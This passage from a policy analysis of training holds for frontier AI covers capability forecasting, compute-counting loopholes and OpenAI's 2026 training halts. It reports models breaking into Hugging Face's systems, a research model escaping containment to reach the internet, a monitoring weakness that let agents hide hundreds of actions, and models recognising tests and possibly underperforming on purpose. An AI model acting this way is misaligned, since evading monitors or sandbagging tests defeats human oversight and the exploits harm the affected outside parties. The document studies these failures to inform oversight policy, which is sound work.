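The interval between those checkpoints is 0.7% of the run. That would be about ten hours of the 60-day pretraining phase in the earlier 90-day example, which is far shorter than any practical spacing of holds.

The model's capability jumped when it learned which parts of the preceding text to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues copied these attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model evidently already had much of what it needed. However, this method requires the later checkpoint, so it cannot be used to warn of a gain in advance.

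These models had at most 410 million parameters, and each test was a single prompt. Planning an attack would draw on many such skills, so a broad score could rise smoothly even if individual skills arrived suddenly, which would fit the gradual climb that Du and colleagues found. One missing skill could also hold back a whole dangerous task until the model learns it. No published experiment settles which is more common in frontier models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes whether abilities emerge suddenly as contested.

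### Predicting an ability before it appears

Fine-tuning can help predict an ability while ordinary test scores are still at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that models fine-tuned on a task begin to improve at a higher pretraining loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the improvement begins in even weaker models.

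They described each task with a flat line that turns upwards at a certain loss:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how steeply the score rises after that. They then fine-tuned several checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, and fitted a second formula for how E moves with the number of examples D:

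E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

Finally, Snell and colleagues reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, so that the formula gave the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning. They checked these forecasts against larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and found them within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks.

They also removed the later checkpoints to find out how early the method would have worked. The last column below applies their results to a training run, assuming the ability appears just as the run ends.

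| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute | Earliest useful point in the run |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times | 23% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 3.9 times | 26% |
| CoLA grammar judgements | 2.3 times | 43% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 53% |

A forecast made a quarter of the way through the run could therefore cover all the remaining training for the first task and almost all of it for the second. The other two tasks would need a later forecast. The method is also somewhat erratic. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though an earlier one and a later one succeeded.

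Snell and colleagues tried a harder case, the programming test APPS, on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that the ability to solve APPS problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model of that size existed to check the prediction.

The main benefit of fine-tuning as an early-warning test is that a developer could trigger a hold based on the forecast, before the ordinary score had moved at all. It also brings testers closer to what a determined attacker would do with stolen weights. But it needs training examples of the dangerous task and produces copies of the model that are better at that task, which the developer then has to protect or delete. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and for models with very different designs.

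### Why a checkpoint understates the finished model

Even a perfect test can give a misleading result in the middle of pretraining, because the developer has not yet lowered the learning rate. A high rate helps the model learn quickly, but the weights keep jumping around a good solution until the rate falls.

In many recent runs, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training, and falls only in a final decay phase. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) reports that the loss of a small open model trained this way barely moved between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, and that almost all of the remaining improvement came during the decay. An observer mistook the plateau for a stall, and an inspector could easily do the same.

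*IMU-1* (2026) measured the effect directly in another small model. Loss was 3.188 with no decay and 3.125 when the learning rate fell over the last 20% of training. The length of the decay mattered. A decay over the last 10% gave a loss of 3.234, worse than with no decay, and one over the last 30% gave 3.172.

A large model's capabilities can change quickly. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a final phase of about 14.2 billion tokens, 1.3% of the run, in which the model's MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. Scores on several easier tests stayed level or fell slightly. In the 60-day pretraining example, that phase would last about 19 hours.

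Developers often save their best data for the end as well, which makes the gap larger. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 developers lowered the learning rate to zero while switching to new mixtures of data. *How2Everything* (2026) tested these models on writing instructions for practical procedures. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.84 to 10.43 over the last fifth of ordinary pretraining, and then to 22.29 after the final phase. The 1-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1.59 to 6.39. These figures do not separate the effects of the learning rate and the data. The results in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model, have the same limitation, because its developers changed the learning rate, the data and the length of the training passages all at once.

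### An example with the Chinchilla formula

In 2022 DeepMind researchers published a formula that shows how slowly loss falls late in a run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second falls as the model gets larger, and the third falls as it sees more text.

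Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values, the second term stays at 0.08 throughout training and only the third changes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) later found errors in the original Chinchilla fit and revised the coefficients, so the table shows both versions.

| Share of tokens | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, 2024 revision |
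|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| 50% | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| 100% | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The last three quarters of the run lower loss by about 0.08, or 0.05 with the revised coefficients. A forecast by Snell's method counts as successful if it is within 0.1, so a successful forecast could be off by more than the total loss reduction over those three quarters.

The formula describes completed runs, so its 1.97 at 50% is for a model whose developer planned to stop there and lowered the learning rate to match. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a checkpoint partway through a longer schedule has a higher loss. If the difference were 0.063, as in IMU-1, the checkpoint's loss would be about 2.03. According to the 2022 formula, a completed run would reach 2.03 with only 19% of the tokens. Testers at the halfway point would underestimate the model's progress by a factor of about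 2.7 in compute, which is more than the slack in Anthropic's original safety buffer. The 0.063 comes from a much smaller model trained on different text, so the true factor could be quite different.

The formula is also unsafe for setting holds years ahead. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the compute gap widened to 50-fold.

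### Testing a finished copy of each checkpoint

Briefly decaying the learning rate on a copy of each checkpoint would make both capability tests and loss readings reflect the finished model more closely. A regulator could ask for this at every hold. It works best when the main run uses a constant learning rate. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) chose such a schedule partly because it allows comparison of checkpoints from different stages. Under the older cosine schedule, the rate has already fallen part of the way by mid-run.

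The request would have to specify the length of the decay and require the data mixture and passage length that the developer plans to use at the end of the real run. Otherwise the branch would miss gains like those in OLMo 2. The rules of the hold must also allow this extra training while the main run is stopped.

The compute needed for these branches varies widely with their length. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used learning-rate decays about 20% as long as the training before them. With holds at 25%, 50% and 75% of pretraining, branches of that length would take 5%, 10% and 15% of the pretraining compute, or 30% in total. Branches as short as Covenant-72B's final phase would take about 2%. A regulator would want evidence that the shorter branch was long enough for the model being tested.

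Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints takes less compute than running a separate learning-rate decay. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that merged models performed about as well as models that had gone through a decay. NVIDIA used the method for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), where it added 2 to 4 points to average benchmark scores while the learning rate was constant. The advantage largely disappeared during the actual decay, over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens, as the ordinary checkpoints caught up. Merging cannot show the effect of data that the model has not yet seen. It would suit frequent checks between holds, with a full decay run at each hold.

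Branches would also improve forecasts. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues predicted the loss of larger models from small ones, and lowering the learning rate at the end of each small run reduced their prediction error by 98%.

### Gains during reinforcement learning

The RL stage can raise scores much faster than late pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition after thousands of RL steps.

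Such gains may also come early in the stage. Microsoft AI designed its RL stage so that performance would rise with the logarithm of training. If a model follows that pattern from the first day of the 25-day RL stage in the earlier example, it makes half of its progress after day 1 by day 5, and about 65% by day 8. The last fixed hold falls on that eighth day, which is day 68 of the whole run. If the total gain is 55 points, about 36 would come before that hold. Holds in this stage would have to be closer together at the start, or testers would have to examine checkpoints every day or two.

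Capabilities probably improve faster in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times faster than other models on three of the four measures it examined, which were concentrated in mathematics and programming. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers. The same is true of attacks on software, since a program can check whether a break-in succeeded. Most laboratory work is harder to check this way, so a biology score might rise more slowly. However, Epoch AI compared different models and did not follow any one of them through training.

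The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted. This eight-month rise spans generations of models, so it cannot show whether the ability emerged within a few days of one run or built up over several runs.

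The gap of almost 30 points between the two November results came from the setup alone. A rule that triggers a hold at a given score would have to specify the setup too, or the same checkpoint could trigger a hold under one setup but not another.

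## OpenAI's training halts of July to September 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its frontier work several times between July and September 2026. The halts overlapped and ended at different times. No compute schedule required them, since the company had already dropped its twofold rule.

| Start | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for resuming | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | An alert that OpenAI traced to a breach at the company Hugging Face | Cybersecurity tests, then research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stronger controls on each piece of work | Gradually, with some work still waiting on 26 August |
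| 7 August | Tests that could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in the Astra model | Astra work that fell short of new security standards | Meeting those standards | Gradually, with much work still waiting on 18 August |
| Not stated (reported on 18 August) | The breach and the Astra finding together | RL training of the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned RL run | Safer research environments and wider monitoring, plus more evidence of good behaviour for the largest run | After two weeks, except for the largest run, which was still on hold on 26 August |
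| 25 September | An incident on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing | 1 October |

OpenAI took all these decisions itself. In its July and August posts, it named nobody who had ordered a halt or approved a restart.

### July: a restart that came too early

On 5 July, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation into an outage in the company's research systems. The team made repairs, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. In late May, another internal team had noticed agents getting internet access without permission, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the outage did not understand the wider problem. Within days of the restart, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

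Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the evaluations, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. The restart in early July in effect released a hold, and the people responsible lacked evidence that their colleagues already had.

OpenAI then widened the halt and stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored limited code execution, and staff then decided case by case what else could resume. The company also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved.

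In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike had checked its account of what the models had done, and that METR and Redwood Research had assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI also briefed its Safety and Security Committee, an internal oversight body, on the new controls. OpenAI did not describe any role for the outside organisations in approving restarts.

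OpenAI said in a July post on models that work for long periods that it had also paused internal use of a new model after earlier incidents. The company turned the failures it had observed into tests and rebuilt its monitoring around whole sequences of actions.

### August: the Astra finding

The August suspension of Astra work is the clearest example of a capability trigger taking effect during development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of tests and expert judgement. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

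A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if, without human help, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level.

OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, which takes less evidence than showing that it was above it. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025. This standard suits a hold because training would otherwise continue while the company waited for proof of danger. But the announcement contained no test scores, so readers could not tell how close Astra had come to the threshold or whether another company would have reached the same conclusion.

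The suspension covered only Astra work that did not yet meet stricter requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the weights. By 18 August, some training and evaluation met these requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still paused. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but did not make their agreement a condition for resuming work.

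The finding delayed Astra's release only briefly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay on 7 August, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

### The two-week pause in reinforcement learning

On 18 August OpenAI reported, without giving dates, that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company described this pause in the past tense, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, so readers could disagree about whether a halt was beginning or had ended. Fortune (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

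OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the July breach, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its internal research. Altman gave a further reason in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath. According to Heath's account, which Mowshowitz quotes on the blog thezvi, unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not reliably behave as intended. Mowshowitz thought this was perhaps the main reason OpenAI responded so forcefully. If so, a judgement about how the models behaved helped trigger the slowdown, and such a judgement is harder to write into a rule than a test score or a break-in.

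OpenAI set the more demanding condition for lifting the hold on its largest planned RL run. It first wanted to use smaller runs to study model behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It gave no score or date that would end the hold, so only the company could decide when the evidence was sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

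### Monitoring and its cost

The August changes included continuous monitoring that can interrupt a run at any time. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and its available reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI required this monitoring for all RL training and evaluation with tools involving models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

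OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Inference is the computing used to run a model, including to generate its attempts at RL tasks. If generating attempts takes 80% of the compute in the 25-day RL stage of the earlier example, monitoring would add 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% to the stage's compute. Without extra chips, the stage would take four days longer, which is a substantial delay but much shorter than a two-week halt.

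### September: a halt after a model got internet access

On 20 September, an internal research model got limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An automatic shutdown should then have stopped the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

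*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED, dates the decision to impose the wider halt to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI's incident report linked the halt to the events of 20 September, although the timing suggested that the website incidents were the cause.

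This halt was broader than the earlier ones, covering training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. It would not resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with alignment improvements instead, so in this case halting meant losing work already done.

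Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the decision to halt, but OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to attack its restricted environments and had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The company also barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models for these attacks. Such models may find flaws that people would miss, but using them meant that OpenAI relied partly on its own models to show that it could contain them.

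### From alert to stop

Detection was much faster in September than in July. OpenAI's models were executing commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, eight days before the alert that led staff to stop the evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In September the alert took at most 15 minutes, and stopping the run became the slow part:

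15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes, or about 2.8 hours.

If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier than they did. For an incident, what the model can do before the stop is a better measure of overshoot than how much training it receives. In the 90-day example, 168 minutes is about 0.1% of the run, and the model would learn very little more in that time, but an agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 900 actions in two and a half hours.

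On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI published new guidelines that come closer to a true hold point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press report, describes how the review should work:

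- Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the safety case, and the team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected training.

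These guidelines name the people who can refuse permission, which the August posts did not. All of these people work for OpenAI, although the Safety and Security Committee can see the case and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it. OpenAI published the guidelines three days before training resumed, while it was still putting them into practice.

The guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That would not have helped on 20 September, because somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes. A safer rule would stop the run automatically unless a person establishes that the alarm is false. The rule would also require developers to test the shutdown mechanism regularly, which they could do during scheduled holds.

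### Incidents as a trigger

An incident trigger starts a hold when a model does something its safeguards should have prevented. It can catch a problem that compute and test scores don't reveal. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July activity, but OpenAI had rated its cyber ability High rather than Critical, so a hold that applied only to Critical models would have let its evaluation continue.

The weakness of an incident trigger is that an incident has to happen first, and Hugging Face had already been breached when OpenAI stopped the July evaluations. The trigger also works only if the developer detects the incident and recognises its importance, and OpenAI's staff did neither reliably before 19 July. An incident that affects another company is hard to conceal. Hugging Face found and disclosed its breach before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible, whereas the public learned of the September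 incident from OpenAI's report.

OpenAI no longer had a compute schedule, so these cases do not prove that one would have been useless. Holds about every 22 days, as in the 90-day example, would have fallen about twice between the warning signs in late May and the breach in July. Inspectors who checked only capability scores would probably have missed the problem. If they had also read the agents' activity logs, they might have found it before anyone outside was affected. A schedule might also have prompted the Astra tests earlier, but OpenAI has not explained why it ran them when it did.

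### What outsiders could check

Outside evaluators saw more of OpenAI's systems than the public did, but their work was not an approval of the restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Such weaknesses matter particularly for incident triggers, because a model that evades monitoring can also avoid setting off a halt.

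The conditions for release were also hard to check from outside. An inspector can confirm that a run has no internet access, but not that a company is "confident" in its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause unnecessary for its own models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies could have been right, since their models and incidents differed, but outsiders had no common standard for comparing them.

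### The commercial explanation

Some critics thought that OpenAI's caution also suited its business. In September, before the second round of halts, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing power and that it had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI could use the chips freed by a training pause to serve paying customers.

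Hetzscholdt (2026) made a similar argument in *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*. Altman cited safety for the company's decision not to go public in 2026, but Hetzscholdt thought mounting losses, the cost of computing and uncertain valuations also contributed. A coordinated slowdown could also raise the suspicion that rivals were agreeing to compete less. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

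In August, OpenAI wrote that the halts had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A later post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the pause in training and evaluation as having a competitive cost, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The post used this to argue for shared rules, alongside the company's proposal on pretraining loss, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the cost.

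The safety and commercial explanations for the halts are compatible. The breach at Hugging Face was real, and a company can pause for good safety reasons when it also needs the chips. The critics showed that OpenAI had commercial motives, but not that it acted on them. Records of how the company used its chips before, during and after each halt would be better evidence, because they would show whether the freed capacity went to safety work, customers or other training runs.

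## How compute counts and test results can be manipulated

OpenAI chose to halt its own work in 2026. A developer under a binding rule might be less willing to stop, and could try to avoid a hold by manipulating its compute count or test results. Honest people can disagree about both, so an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a favourable figure is false.

### The declared plan

If holds are set at fractions of a run, a developer can delay them by exaggerating the run's length. The 90-day run in the earlier example uses 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has holds on days 23, 45 and 68. If the developer declares 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the holds move to days 45, 90 and 135. It can then finish on day 90, as planned, after only one hold during training. It can say the results were good enough to stop early, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise.

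Laws with a compute threshold create the opposite incentive, to understate compute. California's Senate Bill 53, in the text reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, covers a developer that has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that declares a lower figure stays outside the law, at least at first. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reduce this problem by asking developers to estimate their compute before the main pretraining run and, if the estimate is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, to monitor it closely afterwards. A developer that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks.

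A regulator could use one declared figure both to decide who needs a licence and to place the holds. A developer just below the licensing threshold would then need a licence if it exaggerated its plan, but one far above the threshold could still exaggerate freely. Holds at fixed amounts of compute would therefore be safer, because a hold at every 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fall on the same days of the 90-day run whatever length the developer had declared.

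### What counts as training

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A model starts with its main pretraining run, and everything the same company later does to it is part of the same model. Dividing a project into several runs with different names therefore doesn't reset the count. A developer that merges models or starts from existing weights must also count the compute that produced them.

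Many developers train on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. If the data is private, the developer must count the compute used to generate all of it, including any it discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The developer does not have to count the compute behind publicly available synthetic data. It could therefore lower its total by publishing the data, although competitors could then use it too.

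The guidelines also exclude:

- training a "teacher" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation;
- training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, and failed experiments with synthetic data;
- evaluations that do not improve the model.

The exclusion for evaluations suits hold points, because thorough testing does not bring a developer closer to the threshold. The exclusion for teacher models is a larger gap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. It suggests that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model.

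New York lawmakers briefly closed this gap. The state's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers removed that provision in March 2026 and adopted California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That definition counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

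An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, that counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶ operations and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵. Under that wording, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, added 5 × 10²⁵ labelled as fine-tuning, and stayed outside the law with a total of 1.4 × 10²⁶. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

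### One project under four counting rules

Suppose a licence requires a hold when a model's training compute reaches 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer plans the usual 90-day run. Pretraining uses 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the RL stage 1.0 × 10²⁵ and final tuning 0.2 × 10²⁵. Before the run, the developer spent 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP generating private synthetic text with a teacher model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

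| What the rule counts | Total, in 10²⁵ FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2.4 | No hold |
| Pretraining, RL and final tuning (the stages in California's definition) | 3.6 | No hold |
| The same, plus private synthetic data (the EU guidelines) | 4.2 | Hold on day 85 |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 9.2 | Hold before day 1 |

The model is the same in all four cases. Under the EU's method, the hold comes at the end of the RL stage, when only final tuning remains. If the developer publishes its synthetic data, the total falls back to 3.6 × 10²⁵ and the hold no longer applies.

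Rounding can have the same effect. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer whose true total is 4.2 × 10²⁵ could report 3.3 × 10²⁵ and stay within the margin, since 3.3 × 1.3 ≈ 4.3. Deliberately choosing the low figure would violate the best-judgement condition, but an inspector would have to prove intent. A hold rule could avoid this dispute by assuming that the true total is 30% above the reported figure, and so stopping the run at a reported 3.1 × 10²⁵.

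Schedules based on effective compute are more vulnerable to manipulation because errors in the compute count and the efficiency estimate multiply. In the earlier example, a wrong efficiency estimate made a sixfold rise look fourfold. If the developer had also used 1.3 times the compute it reported, the true rise would have been 6 × 1.3 = 7.8-fold, well past Anthropic's original safety buffer.

### When another company continues the training

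The EU guidelines treat later work by an independent company differently. That company generally takes on a model developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* defends this high limit as a way to spare most businesses that fine-tune models from these duties.

Successive modifications can more than double a model's compute even if each stays below the one-third limit. If three independent companies each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the total grows by a factor of 1.3³ ≈ 2.2. The original developer could not arrange this through a front company, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. The limit is also only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly.

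Such changes do happen. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), reports seeing institutions quickly change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of its original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a limit of 15%. They reason that a 2% fall in loss is the smallest reliable sign of improvement, and estimate that this takes

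0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more compute. But they also cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved some results with only 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. Their limit comes from pretraining loss, which reveals little about gains from reinforcement learning.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) treats compute as a way to choose which models to examine, which should be used alongside tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers can manipulate those tests too.

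### Choosing which result to report

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

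Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the experiment does not depend on their motives.

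LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the error ranges of the identical copies overlapped, and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It added that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main point, since a company could still use the scores to choose which model to release. LMArena was right that the difference between the copies was probably noise, but picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate a model's ability.

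A developer trying to avoid a hold could repeat the test with new questions each time and report only the lowest score. In the earlier 100-task example, a model with a true success rate of 55% had a 13% chance of staying below an alert score of 50 on a single test. The chance that at least one score falls below 50 rises quickly as the test is repeated.

| Tests run | Chance that the lowest score avoids the alert |
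|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 27 | 98% |

The last row uses Meta's number of private versions. A developer could also choose among checkpoints, prompts or tools and justify each choice on technical grounds.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena's *Our Response* promised instead that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score would be provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. An inspector could adapt both ideas by requiring developers to register each test before running it, and by using new questions to repeat any test with a result near the alert score, since a lucky low score is unlikely to recur. Registration works only if the developer cannot run unregistered tests first, which is difficult to ensure on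 the developer's own computers.

### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation also produces low scores, even when nobody falsifies anything, and may result from a lack of time. In 2024, Anthropic wrote of an early assessment that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team later said that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that better testing would not have changed the conclusion because the model was far enough below the danger thresholds.

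That reasoning was sensible for a weak model, but it becomes less safe as models approach the thresholds, because better elicitation is then more likely to change the result. Readers can also learn little from a published conclusion about the effort behind it. In this case, they learned of the problem because Anthropic and its staff disclosed it.

Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard programming test. A developer whose model has set off an alert may therefore have a good argument that the score exaggerates the model's practical ability. But the developer could use the same argument to dismiss a real warning, so an inspector should ask for evidence about the specific test.

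### Models that recognise tests

In a note of 16 November 2026, the METR researchers Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish capability tests from alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves. The researchers had AI agents investigate 36 capability tests and 19 alignment tests. Models could often tell the two apart because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

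A model that recognised a capability test might deliberately underperform, making its score too low even if the developer had tested it honestly. However, recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. Deliberate underperformance is a greater problem for capability triggers than for fixed holds, because a model's answers cannot change the amount of compute used to train it. Both schedules are vulnerable if the same tests decide whether training may resume.

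### What a low score is worth

Fixed-interval and capability-triggered holds give developers different reasons to test badly. A routine hold has a cost, and a high score adds to that cost if it leads to a full review and a longer stop.

| Schedule | Cost after a low score | Cost after a high score | Saving from a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hold | H | H + R | R |
| Capability trigger | 0 | H + R | H + R |

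A capability trigger gives developers more reason to test weakly than a fixed schedule does, because a low score avoids both the hold and the full review. A fixed hold happens whatever the test result, so its timing gives the developer no reason to aim for a low score, although the decision to end the hold may. If a routine hold takes 5 days and a full review another 15, a low score saves 20 days under the trigger and 15 under the fixed schedule.

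A false low score is also less likely to be caught under a trigger, because it keeps the run from stopping. At a fixed hold, the run stops whatever the score, and reviewers can examine the checkpoint and test records. The EU code gives companies a similar incentive to score low. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) states that a company need not hire outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Low scores on the company's own tests could help it show that a model qualifies.

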